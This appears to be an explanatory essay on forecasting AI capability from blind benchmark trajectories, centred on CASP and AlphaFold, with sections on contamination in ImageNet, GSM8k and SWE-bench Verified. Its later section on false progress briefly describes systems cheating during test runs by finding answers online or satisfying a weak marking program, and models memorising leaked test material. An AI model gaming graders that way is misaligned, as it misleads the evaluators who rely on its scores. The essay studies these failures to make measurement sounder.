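# Using blind benchmark trajectories to forecast AI capability progress

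## What is a blind benchmark, and why would a forecaster want one?

A benchmark is a set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. Someone runs a computer system on the problems, compares its answers with a key, and averages the marks into a score. Researchers mostly use these scores to compare systems. If groups have attempted the same benchmark for years, the best score at each date forms a series, called the benchmark's trajectory, which forecasters can try to extend into the future.

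A score depends on the test conditions as well as the system. In 2024, ARC Prize, a non-profit that maintains a family of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI, ran two leaderboards. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), entrants on one could spend up to $10,000 on calls to commercial models, while entrants on the other had about $10 of computing per entry. The top scores on the two leaderboards were close, which surprised the organisers. If they had been far apart, a forecaster who combined the two lists would have been measuring budgets as well as methods.

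A worse problem arises when a system has access to the answers before the test. Protein structure prediction had this problem early. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, and the task is to compute that shape from the amino acid sequence. Around 1990 several approaches seemed to be advancing fast, but they disappointed when people applied them to real cases. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) attributes some of the reported successes to "postdiction", meaning that the predictors may already have known the structures they were predicting. In 1994 a group around John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to prevent this. It has run every two years since.

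Contamination is the general name for test problems or answers getting into a system, either through its training data or through the choices of developers who watch the test scores while they build. This can happen without cheating, since a language model's training data may cover much of the web and accidentally include a published test and its answer key. A benchmark is blind to the extent that it blocks these routes, and benchmarks differ a good deal in how fully they do so.

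### Degrees of blindness

Anyone can download the questions and answers of a public test, so developers can tune their systems to them. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 edition of the puzzles, has a public evaluation set of 120 tasks. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a solver whose final settings the developer tuned on those tasks. The solver scored 76.11% on them and 72.9% on hidden tasks that were not used in development. The gap was only about three percentage points, but the developer could not have measured it without the hidden tasks. In its 2024 contest, ARC Prize treated a score as overfit, meaning too closely fitted to the visible tasks, if the public and hidden results differed by more than ten percentage points.

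A held-out test set has answers that the examiner keeps secret. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, splits such a set in two. Entrants see a live score on one part during the competition and learn their result on the other only at the end. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) explains that the split exists because scores reveal information about the answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions and an entrant resubmits with one answer changed. If the score rises by one point, the new answer is right. With enough resubmissions, the entrant could recover all the answers. A developer who keeps whatever changes raise the score is doing the same thing more slowly. By 2024 ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores against one private set of 100 tasks, and its organisers acknowledged the risk.

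Commercial models are harder to test blind because they run on their owners' machines, so the examiner has to send the questions there. This makes a test semi-private. The examiner keeps the answer key, but the company receives the questions and could store them, have people solve them and train on the result. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private tasks, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes as carrying "some risk of leakage", and another 120 fully private tasks for final competition scoring. So the closed models that often hold the highest scores are tested on the less blind of the two hidden sets. The successor benchmark keeps this division, but its public tasks, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), serve only to demonstrate the format and deliberately leave out much of what the hidden tasks contain, so that practising on them helps less.

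Outsiders cannot rerun a test they cannot see, so they have to trust whoever holds it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) makes this criticism of several well-known benchmarks with unreleased questions, including FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions across many fields). The FACTS Grounding leaderboard compromises by publishing half its questions. Outsiders can then check part of the test, and a model that does much better on the published half has probably seen those questions in training.

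In a prospective test, entrants submit their answers before the correct ones exist, or while only the laboratory measuring them has them. CASP is the main example. One of its 2020 targets was a membrane protein from a microbe. The laboratory of Lupas and colleagues had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade but could not work out the structure until one of the entries helped, so there was no answer to leak during the test. Most CASP targets are less extreme, but their answers still need to be kept secret for only a few months rather than years.

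### One round of CASP

Measuring a protein's structure takes long and often uncertain laboratory work, by X-ray crystallography, nuclear magnetic resonance or cryo-electron microscopy, whereas its sequence is easy to obtain. CASP's organisers begin each round by asking laboratories for structures that they have nearly solved, or have solved but not yet published. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 laboratory groups from 15 countries offered 103 structures for the 2024 round. CASP's call for targets for the 2026 round bars laboratories from disclosing their structures in papers, preprints, conference material or public database entries until modelling ends. A laboratory can also deposit its structure in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and mark it as a CASP target. The archive then withholds it, currently for eight weeks.

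The organisers then publish the sequences, a few each working day over roughly three months. In the 2018 and 2020 rounds, human teams had about three weeks for each target and automatic servers had 72 hours. The server predictions show what a method can do without an expert correcting it. The organisers have shortened the human deadline over time to keep the test blind. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the overview of the seventh round in 2006, records that they tightened deadlines to about three weeks because experimental results were leaking and spoiling targets. In the same round, a tracking system watched for structures released early and flagged the affected targets for cancellation, according to *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities*. For 2026, CASP's *Questions and Answers* usually give human teams two weeks, and each team may submit up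 to five models of a structure.

When the measured structures arrive, the organisers cut them into evaluation units, usually the separately folding parts of a protein called domains. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) reports that 52 proteins and complexes yielded 96 units for the main contest in 2020. Independent assessors compare the entries with the measured structures. They see group numbers, not names, so the judging is blind too, and CASP bars them from competing in the parts they judge (CASP, 2026). The round closes with a conference and a special issue of a journal. CASP publishes all the models, including the bad ones.

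Laboratories choose when to announce results, so a forecaster who relies on announcements gets a series of successes. A CASP series has a point every two years whether or not anyone did well, and each point covers all the entrants. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 groups entered about 200 methods in 2024. Entry is voluntary, though, so the series omits any group that chooses not to enter, however good its method.

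### What a GDT_TS score means

CASP's main accuracy score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It runs from 0 to 100. The assessor's software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and looks at a single carbon atom in each amino acid, the alpha carbon, which marks the course of the protein's backbone. It then finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and takes the mean:

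GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A model with 30% of its atoms within 1 Å, 50% within 2 Å, 75% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å scores 62.5, the average of the four percentages. The loose cutoffs give credit to a model that is roughly right, and only the tight ones separate good models from excellent ones. Averaging the raw error over all atoms works worse on poor models, because one badly misplaced segment can make the average error large even when the method got another part right.

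Some score ranges have a rough physical meaning. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) puts a random model at 20 to 30. Above about 50 the model has the correct overall fold, and above about 75 many of the atomic details are also right. Experimental accuracy begins somewhere above 90, though experts differ slightly on where. In their overview of the 2020 round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues reason that even a perfect prediction would rarely score 100, because measured structures contain errors. They take about 90 as the practical limit because the trend lines of earlier rounds reached that level for the easiest proteins. Lupas and colleagues, who assessed entries in the same round, set the threshold at 95.

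The disagreement matters for forecasting because it concerns where the ceiling is. A test is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates systems. CASP's single-protein test seems to be saturated. Accuracy rose slightly between the 2020 and 2022 rounds and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, even though a newer version of the leading method had come out in the meantime. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the plateau to experimental error in the measured structures, not to the methods. A forecaster who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that research had stalled, and one who had extended a straight line through the earlier scores would soon have been predicting scores above the maximum of 100.

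### From scores to a trajectory

A list of scores becomes a trajectory when the task, difficulty and scoring stay the same from one date to the next, and the dates are regular. CASP does well on both dates and scoring. *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* notes that assessors have used GDT_TS since 1998. When assessors change their criteria, they also apply the previous round's criteria where possible, so that readers can see the effect of the change.

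Difficulty is harder to keep constant, because every round has new proteins. CASP therefore rates each target by how closely it resembles proteins of known structure, in sequence and in shape. A target with a close relative is easy, since a predictor can start from the relative's structure and adjust it. The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative. The organisers can then compare rounds at equal difficulty. When scores on free-modelling targets jumped in 2018, Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked whether that year's proteins had been easier, and found only very small differences in average difficulty across the three latest rounds.

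This helps a lot but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Evaluation of template‐based modeling in CASP13* points out that assessors use judgement when they divide proteins into evaluation units, and that their decisions depend partly on how well the predictors did. If a group places two domains correctly relative to each other, assessors may score them as one larger unit, where earlier they would have scored two small ones. As methods improve, the units grow, so the scores understate the improvement.

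Since then the organisers have begun to raise the difficulty on purpose. In their call for 2026 targets, they tell laboratories that CASP probably does not want structures that AlphaFold3, a leading prediction program, can model well. Before 2024 entrants always learned how many copies of each chain a protein complex contained, but now they have to make a first attempt without that information. These changes are sensible ways to push the field forward, but they make it harder for a forecaster to compare scores across years. A dip in 2026 could be due entirely to harder proteins.

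Every benchmark has to trade blindness against comparability. Fresh questions keep a test blind but make one year hard to compare with the next, while fixed questions make the comparison exact but leave the test a little less blind after each use. CASP uses fresh questions and corrects for difficulty afterwards. Most tests of language models use fixed questions. Many publish their questions and answers, while a minority, including ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, keep at least some hidden. When a fixed test is no longer blind or has become saturated, its makers may release a harder edition, as ARC Prize has done twice, and the trajectory has to start again.

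### Three inferences that are easy to run together

The most obvious use for a series that has passed all these checks is to infer future scores from past ones. Blindness makes it more likely that the recorded gains came from real improvement rather than leaked answers, but it doesn't ensure that whatever produced those gains will keep producing them at the same rate.

Even a correct forecast of a score can lead to a wrong conclusion about capability. GDT_TS measures how accurately a method predicts the position of a protein's backbone, but a drug designer may want to know how tightly a small molecule binds to that protein, and a biologist may want to know how the protein changes shape when it binds to another molecule. In 2024, methods that matched experimental results on most single proteins still did badly on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds, when there was no similar known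 structure to copy from.

The leader's score may also be a poor guide to everyone else's. A trajectory records the best result at each date, which may come from one laboratory with unusual resources or from no single system at all. CASP's best-known curves use the most accurate predicted structure submitted for each protein, regardless of which group submitted it. In 2024 that composite scored higher than the best individual group, so even the leading group had no method that performed as well as the curve.

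## What did blind tests of protein structure prediction show, and who foresaw it?

CASP's organisers plot its trajectory with one line for each round. For every protein, they plot the GDT_TS of the most accurate model submitted against the protein's difficulty, then fit a line through the points. The lines have long been high for easy proteins, because predictors could copy from a relative's known structure, but for most of CASP's history they dropped steeply for hard ones.

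Accuracy improved fast in the early rounds, though from a very low level. After that, the lines plotting accuracy against protein difficulty hardly moved for many years, as Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe in their overview of the 2018 round. In 2018 the line stayed level, above 60, out to the hardest proteins. In 2020 it ran from about 95 for the easiest proteins to about 85 for the hardest.

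Mohammed AlQuraishi, who entered the 2018 round with his own method, plotted a different series in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post of December 2018. He used the mean GDT_TS of the two top-ranked groups on free-modelling targets. His curve is flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012, starts to rise in 2014 and climbs steeply in 2016. Our World in Data's *Protein folding prediction accuracy* charts a third series, the best team's median score on the same class of targets. A forecaster who relied on the organisers' lines would have dated the field's revival to 2018, but AlQuraishi's curve puts it at least one round earlier.

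The table combines the organisers' figures with AlQuraishi's description of 2014 and 2016. The contact column gives the precision of an intermediate step, explained below, that accounts for much of the rise. The 2014 figure in that column is inferred from the organisers' remark that precision almost doubled in the next round.

| Round | Precision of predicted contacts (best group) | Structures on the hardest targets | Leading approach to hard targets |
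|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 (1994) and the next few rounds | – | Very low GDT_TS, rising fast | Search for the lowest-energy shape |
| About 2002 to CASP10 (2012) | 20% or slightly more | Nearly flat | Search for the lowest-energy shape |
| CASP11 (2014) | Roughly 25% | Small rise | First gains from co-evolution |
| CASP12 (2016) | 47% | Large rise in the top group's mean | Better co-evolution statistics |
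| CASP13 (2018) | 70% | Best models above 60 | Deep networks, including AlphaFold |
| CASP14 (2020) | – | Best models about 85 | AlphaFold 2 |

### Reading contacts from evolution

Before the 2010s, a predictor had two options. If the protein shared perhaps 25–30% of its amino acids with a relative of known structure, the predictor could use the relative as a scaffold. Otherwise the predictor had to search for the shape with the lowest energy, on the theory that proteins settle into it. *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026), an essay by a reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, explains that this search rarely worked because the energy formulas were crude and the space of possible shapes was enormous and full of false minima.

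Co-evolution offered a way to narrow the search. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often requires a change in the other to keep the protein stable. Researchers can therefore line up the sequences of many related proteins (a multiple sequence alignment) and look for positions that tend to change together, which are probably close to each other in the fold. Structural biologists call two amino acids a contact if they lie within 8 Å of each other, and even a few contacts between distant parts of the chain rule out most wrong shapes.

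The idea dates from 1994, but for about twenty years it gave poor results because of indirect correlation. If A touches B and B touches C, A and C also tend to change together, although they may be far apart. The newer statistical methods fitted a single model to all pairs at once, which let them separate direct links from indirect ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this was the key algorithmic advance behind the 2016 results.

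To measure contact precision for a protein of length L, CASP's assessors consider only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain, take the L/5 contacts in which a method is most confident, and check what share of them are real. A protein of 200 amino acids gives 40 predictions. A method would get 8 of them right at the old precision of 20%, about 19 at 47%, and 28 at the 70% that the best group reached in 2018.

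These methods needed several hundred related sequences to work well. AlQuraishi attributes the lack of progress in 2014 to this requirement, since most free-modelling targets had too few known relatives. By 2018 the leading groups had turned to deep neural networks, which treat the table of all possible pairs as an image and learn from known structures which patterns of contacts are plausible. The networks needed fewer relatives. For ten of the 31 free-modelling targets, all of the top L/5 contacts in the best prediction were right.

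Some of the gain may have come from data instead of method. AlQuraishi noticed that co-evolution programs scored better in 2018 even when they had not changed since 2016, and he attributed this to the growth of sequence databases. But the organisers found that one new source, sequences collected in bulk from environmental samples, had only a modest effect. A CASP score depends on that year's databases as well as the program, so scores could have risen for a while without any new ideas.

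### What AlphaFold changed

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first entered CASP in 2018. Few outsiders could have included its entry in a forecast. According to the *Coevolution* essay, when John Jumper, who later co-created AlphaFold 2, interviewed for a job there, nobody would admit that the group worked on protein structure. Sosnick (2023) lists what made the problem attractive for AI: a massive search, over 100,000 known structures to train on, and an easy way to measure success. John Moult, CASP's co-founder, says in Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* (2026) that the company picked a problem on which it could find out cleanly whether it had succeeded. A good blind test may therefore attract an entrant whose results depart from the previous trend.

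The first AlphaFold predicted distances. A contact map records only whether two amino acids lie within 8 Å of each other. AlphaFold's network instead gave each pair a probability for every range of distances, and the program turned these probabilities into penalties. In outline, the penalty for placing a pair at distance d is

penalty(d) = −log( P(d) / P₀(d) )

where P(d) is the network's probability for that distance in this particular protein and P₀(d) is a reference probability that corrects for distances that are common anyway. Likely distances cost little and unlikely ones cost a lot. The program added up the penalties for all pairs, combined them with a conventional physics-based energy, and adjusted the shape step by step in whichever direction lowered the total.

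DeepMind's team first tried more elaborate ways of assembling proteins from fragments, and found only halfway through the 2018 round that plain downhill adjustment was good enough. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had independently moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances, but he kept only the most probable distance for each pair, not the full distribution. Yang Zhang's group, which came second, still used contacts and made up for it with a much more sophisticated folding program. AlQuraishi thinks the academics had enough pieces between them to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. The groups hadn't combined these pieces because they guarded their methods until each round's results came out.

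He also guessed that about half of AlphaFold's improvement came from its simple ideas and half from careful engineering of the network, and he concluded that academic groups should be able to improve substantially fairly soon. They did improve by 2020, when the automatic servers, none of which were DeepMind's, performed about as well as the best entries of any kind had in 2018.

### What AlphaFold 2 changed

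The first AlphaFold, like its competitors, reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions before predicting the structure. AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the aligned sequences. One part of the network, the Evoformer, extracted the co-evolutionary signal and built an internal representation of the structure. A second part, the structure module, turned this representation into coordinates, and the system then passed its results back through both parts to refine them.

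Pair statistics discard any pattern that involves three or more positions. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, his blog post on the 2020 round, AlQuraishi suggested that access to the full alignment may let the network pick up such patterns. He also noted that the network's accuracy barely seemed to depend on how many relatives a protein had. Needing many relatives had been a main weakness of the approach.

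The other big change was that DeepMind could train the system end to end, on the error in the final structure. Earlier networks were trained to predict distances, which a separate program then turned into a shape. Those distances could contradict one another. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be 15 Å apart, but a network that predicts each distance separately may still predict that. A system that produces coordinates has to resolve such contradictions itself.

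AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS across all the 2020 targets was 92.4. Five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two of those were for proteins whose structures were measured by nuclear magnetic resonance, and such proteins can lack a single well-defined shape. The other three were for proteins that belonged to larger complexes, and the program modelled only single chains. On free-modelling targets, Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the best models scored 80 or more for 75% of proteins and above 90 for about 30%.

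These figures may understate AlphaFold 2's accuracy on hard proteins. Most of the free-modelling proteins had lower-quality experimental data than the easy ones, so some of the remaining disagreement between model and measurement could be due to experimental error. The organisers couldn't separate this from errors in the model. AlphaFold 2 may have been nearly as accurate on hard proteins as on easy ones, with experimental error causing much of the ten-point slope in the 2020 line.

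The result also challenged the assumption of CASP's organisers that methods that learn from sequences and known structures would eventually hit a limit, and that atomic accuracy would require simulating the physics. Because of this assumption, they had added a refinement category in 2008, in which groups try to improve an approximate model. In 2020 no refined model came near what AlphaFold 2 had produced directly, and the organisers concluded that the assumption was probably wrong. Moult, who had run the contest since 1994, called the improvement "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* (2025).

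### AlQuraishi's forecast of December 2018

AlQuraishi was well placed to forecast the 2020 result. He was then a research fellow at Harvard and later co-founded OpenFold, an open project to reproduce AlphaFold, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. He had built one of the first systems to train structure prediction end to end, so he knew the methods first-hand. His system had just done badly at CASP13, and he had no obvious reason to flatter DeepMind.

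AlQuraishi took the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12 as the normal rate of progress. Zhang's group, which came second in 2018, improved on the previous round by almost exactly that amount. He estimated that AlphaFold improved on it by about 1.8 times as much.

That norm is the average of only two gains, and they were very unequal. Elsewhere in the post he remarks that the advance from 2014 to 2016 was about as large, in absolute terms, as DeepMind's. Since AlphaFold's first gain was 1.8 times the average, the 2016 gain must also have been about 1.8 times the average, and the 2014 gain about 0.2 times. He called AlphaFold's result an "anomalous leap", which is fair against the average, but someone who compared it only with 2016 would have seen no acceleration. The *Coevolution* essay credits the first AlphaFold with more progress in one round than the field had made in a decade.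 That might be true of the flat decade before 2012, but it doesn't fit AlQuraishi's figures for the ten years up to 2018.

He based his forecast on the new rate. He wrote that if the trend continued with AlphaFold included, the mean GDT_TS on these targets might reach about 85 in perhaps two more rounds, meaning 2022. At that point, one could call the problem of predicting a protein's overall shape solved.

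He then gave several reasons to distrust his own extrapolation. He saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue, at least without new conceptual breakthroughs. Forecasters in other areas of machine learning could count on ever more training data, but laboratories weren't producing new protein structures at an increasing rate. The boost from DeepMind's engineering came with its entry into the field and might not repeat. He also redrew the graph with GDT_HA, a stricter measure than GDT_TS that rewards fine detail. On that graph the same methods were much further from a solution, so extrapolating from it would have given a later year.

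These were good reasons in 2018, even though the conceptual breakthrough he had named as a condition later came. He could not have predicted from the scores when it would come. In 2020 he said that until someone finds the route to a scientific solution, it may be a year or a century away.

### How the forecast turned out

His forecast of 85 was for free-modelling targets only, while AlphaFold 2's 92.4 is a median over all targets, including the easy ones. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that his forecast was seven points too low.

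The closest comparison is with the hard end of the organisers' 2020 line, at about 85. The comparison is imperfect because the line uses the best model from any group, whereas he was tracking one group's mean. This made little difference in 2020, since other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. If 75% of the free-modelling targets reached 80 and only about 30% passed 90, the median was also between those scores. So the score he forecast for this class of protein was roughly right, but it was reached in 2020 instead of 2022.

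The error looks larger when the trend is used to forecast 2020 itself. Going from a little over 60 in 2018 to 85 in 2022 takes about 12 points per round, which would have put the 2020 score in the low 70s. The actual score was about a dozen points higher, so the top score rose about twice as much in that round as even the AlphaFold-adjusted trend implied.

After CASP14, some people on Twitter quoted the 2018 post as a successful prediction, but AlQuraishi rejected the credit. He had expected that by 2022 methods would get the overall shape right, with a median GDT_TS between 70 and 90 and a typical backbone error of about 4 Å. AlphaFold 2 reduced the error to 1.6 Å two years before that. When he first heard that DeepMind was going to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of about 80. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, and thought they might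 require physical simulation.

He admits that he never wrote down his expectation about the late 2020s, so he is recalling it after the event and it deserves less weight than the published 85. If he remembers correctly, he expected the last stretch to take longer than his own trend line implied. That line rises 12 points per round and would have passed 90 by about 2023, which is a better forecast than his. But it would also have passed the maximum score of 100 shortly after 2024, so this is weak support for extrapolating in a straight line.

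The rest of the field stayed closer to his expectations. He noted in 2020 that, judging by the next-best group, a typical error of 4 Å by 2022 would have been about right. His trend already included the first AlphaFold's jump and seems to have fit the progress of groups building on that method, but it did not account for DeepMind's move to a new one.

### What a series this short can support

CASP had held thirteen rounds by the end of 2018, but AlQuraishi was extrapolating the progress made over only the last four. The three gains between those rounds were about 0.2, 1.8 and 1.8 in his units. If each of the next two rounds had repeated the smallest gain, the 2022 score would have been in the low 60s. If each had repeated the largest, it would have been about 85. His forecast was thus already at the top of the range that the recent record supported, and AlphaFold 2 reached the forecast level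 in half the time.

A longer window wouldn't have helped. Someone who fitted a line in 2012 to the previous ten years would have forecast no progress, just before progress resumed. AlQuraishi told readers to take his rates "with a mountainful of salt". The confidence intervals on his graph cover only the uncertainty in the scores of past rounds, not what someone might invent.

Each round's mean score is also noisier than it looks. The 2018 round had 31 free-modelling targets, so a single protein that scores 40 points below the others lowers the mean by about 1.3 points, which is nearly as much as the gain of 2014 on the rough conversion used above. Target difficulty was stable up to 2018, but the organisers rated the 2020 proteins as harder than those of the previous few rounds, so the raw scores understate that year's gain. AlQuraishi had worried that 2020 might have been an easy year.

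Contact precision showed signs of progress earlier than the structure scores did. It rose by more than 20 points in 2016 and again in 2018. Because accurate contacts lead fairly directly to accurate structures, a forecaster who followed both measures had reason to expect more progress after 2016. People in the field had even better information. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu posted a preprint on predicting distances, and AlQuraishi recalls talk among some researchers that Xu would win. They correctly anticipated the kind of method but not who would use it best. There seem to have been no comparable advance signs of AlphaFold 2.

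### The grant behind the series

Each CASP round adds a single data point, so one cancelled round would leave a four-year gap. CASP depends on outside money to avoid that. Bigler, writing for the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), says one of the institute's grants supports CASP. NIH's record of that grant, *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, shows an award of $638,990 for the 2024 fiscal year and a project period that ended on 31 May 2025, between the 2024 and 2026 rounds.

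The 2026 round went ahead. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques for Protein Structure Prediction* (2026) announces that predictions closed on 11 September and that results will appear the day before the conference opens on 30 November. Conscience's *Introducing BEACON* (2026) reports that in February CASP joined BEACON, a new consortium of organisations that run scientific benchmarks. CASP's website still credits the institute as its sponsor, but that doesn't establish that the institute renewed the grant, and it is unclear whether a 2028 round will have funding.

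## How well does blindness protect a trend from false progress?

CASP's record of progress is trustworthy partly because entrants had no answers to train on. Most tests of AI systems offer weaker protection, so their scores can rise without any gain in ability. This can happen in four ways, and hiding the answers prevents only some of them.

### Ways to gain points without gaining ability

The simplest way to produce false progress is to train on the test. A model that has seen a question and its answer can repeat the answer without being able to work it out. A prospective test rules this out, and so does a held-out test while it stays secret. A semi-private test protects against it only if companies don't reuse the questions.

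Developers can also submit many versions of a system and keep whichever scores highest. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test has 1,000 questions. Chance alone would make their scores vary with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the versions' errors are independent, selection alone will raise the developer's best score to between 73% and 74% on average. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent this, because the developer needs only the scores. To prevent it, the examiner has to mark the final entry on a second hidden set, as Kaggle does with its private leaderboards.

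*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) plots contests whose private scores ended up far from the public scores entrants saw during the contest. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in Kaggle's Higgs boson contest that adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth out of almost 2,000 participants on the private one. That is still a very good result, so the tuning exaggerated a real ability. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle contests, ranks them against the private leaderboards because its developers found that entries sometimes overfit the public ones.

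Practice on the format raises scores too. Developers who know that a test consists of short word problems with whole-number answers can generate thousands of similar problems and train on them. The model improves at that kind of problem and perhaps at nothing else. No degree of blindness, including CASP's, prevents this while the format is public. The examiner's only remedy is to keep part of the format secret, as ARC Prize has tried to do with the hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-3.

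Finally, a system can cheat during the run, either by finding the answer online or by satisfying the marking program without solving the problem. A held-out or prospective test prevents the first kind of cheating if the answer isn't anywhere the system can reach, but a weak marking program will still pass bad answers even when the questions are secret.

Some cases are hard to classify. FrontierMath, run by the research institute Epoch AI, allows web search because its problems aren't public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro later solved a problem in the hardest tier that no model had solved before. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model seems to have done so by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known that the preprint existed. A human mathematician would have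 used the preprint too, and doing so wasn't cheating, but the solution needed less mathematics than the problem was meant to test.

### Rebuilding a test from scratch

Researchers can measure false progress directly by making a new test in the same way as the old one and running the same systems on both. The best-known attempt used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, computer-vision researchers had been tuning their models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade, so it was reasonable to suspect that part of their progress was overfitting.

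Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 images from Flickr, the photo-hosting site used for the original images. They collected photographs uploaded in a similar period and hired workers to check them under the original instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, with the best model falling from 83% to 72%. On a looser measure that accepts the correct label anywhere in a model's five best guesses, the best model of 2018 fell from 96% to 90%. The winner of the 2013 ImageNet competition had scored 89% on the old images, so this drop equaled about five years of progress.

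To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Write S for the old test and S′ for the new one, D and D′ for the populations of images that the two tests sample, and L for a model's error rate:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is overfitting to the particular test images, the middle bracket is any difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the last is sampling luck. For 10,000 images, sampling luck comes to about one point either way, which leaves overfitting and difficulty. We can separate these two by comparing a long series of models, but not from a single model's results. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old images, so they should have lost the most if overfitting were the cause.

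They lost slightly less. Across models from the whole decade, the scores followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scores 70% on the original ImageNet test images scores about 57.5% on the new ones collected by Recht and colleagues, and a model that scores 80% on the original scores about 68.6% on the new ones. A ten-point gain on the old test therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven points on the new one. The ranking barely changed, and AlexNet, the network that began the deep-learning era in vision, was 64th on both lists. The new images were harder, even though the team had tried to copy every step of the original collection process. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

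This is mostly good news for forecasters, because the rate of progress on ImageNet was real. The level of accuracy was much less reliable. The formula implies that a model would need over 99% on the old images to reach 90% on the new ones, so a forecast of when vision systems would reach 90% depended heavily on details of how the photographs were selected.

Researchers kept the training images for these classifiers separate from the test images, but language models trained on web text are more likely to have seen test questions during training. This was an obvious concern for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, because the top models were scoring above 95% on it by mid-2024. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned a new version, GSM1k, with 1,205 problems that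 people wrote without help from language models.

The GSM1k team took more care than most to match the difficulty of GSM8k. Problem writers had to produce the same mix of short and long solutions, and the team discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched. People shown four GSM8k problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, other volunteers solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k was if anything a little easier. Two language models built before GSM8k came out did about equally well on both.

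Some models' accuracy nevertheless fell by up to 8%. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at nearly every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, although this explained only about a third of the variation. The strongest models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, had little or no drop. The affected models could still solve problems they hadn't memorised. Phi-2 lost 6% but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

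The leading models showed little overfitting, so leaks in GSM8k did little to distort the trajectory. They would have done more to distort an estimate of the gap between leading and weaker models, because the inflated scores belonged mainly to the weaker ones. GSM1k copies GSM8k's format so closely that a model trained heavily on that format would do well on both tests, and comparing the scores couldn't reveal that training.

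A recent comparison found a much larger drop. *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on OpenAI's 2026 model of that name, reports that the model scored 100% on a benchmark of software exploits and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities have public write-ups, so leakage could account for much of the 61-point drop. But the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, just as the new photographs were harder to classify. Separating these explanations would require a check on difficulty like the one Zhang and colleagues made, or scores from a range of older models. The figure is also second-hand and covers only one model.

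### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that soon became a standard measure of AI coding. Each problem is a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes a set of tests it can't see during the run. However, the original issues and the programmers' fixes are public, so the benchmark was never blind with respect to training.

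OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes two faults in the benchmark, one of which is leaked problems. To look for leaks, OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out details. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the problem description for at least some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI doesn't say what share of the 500 problems had leaked or how many points the leaks added to scores.

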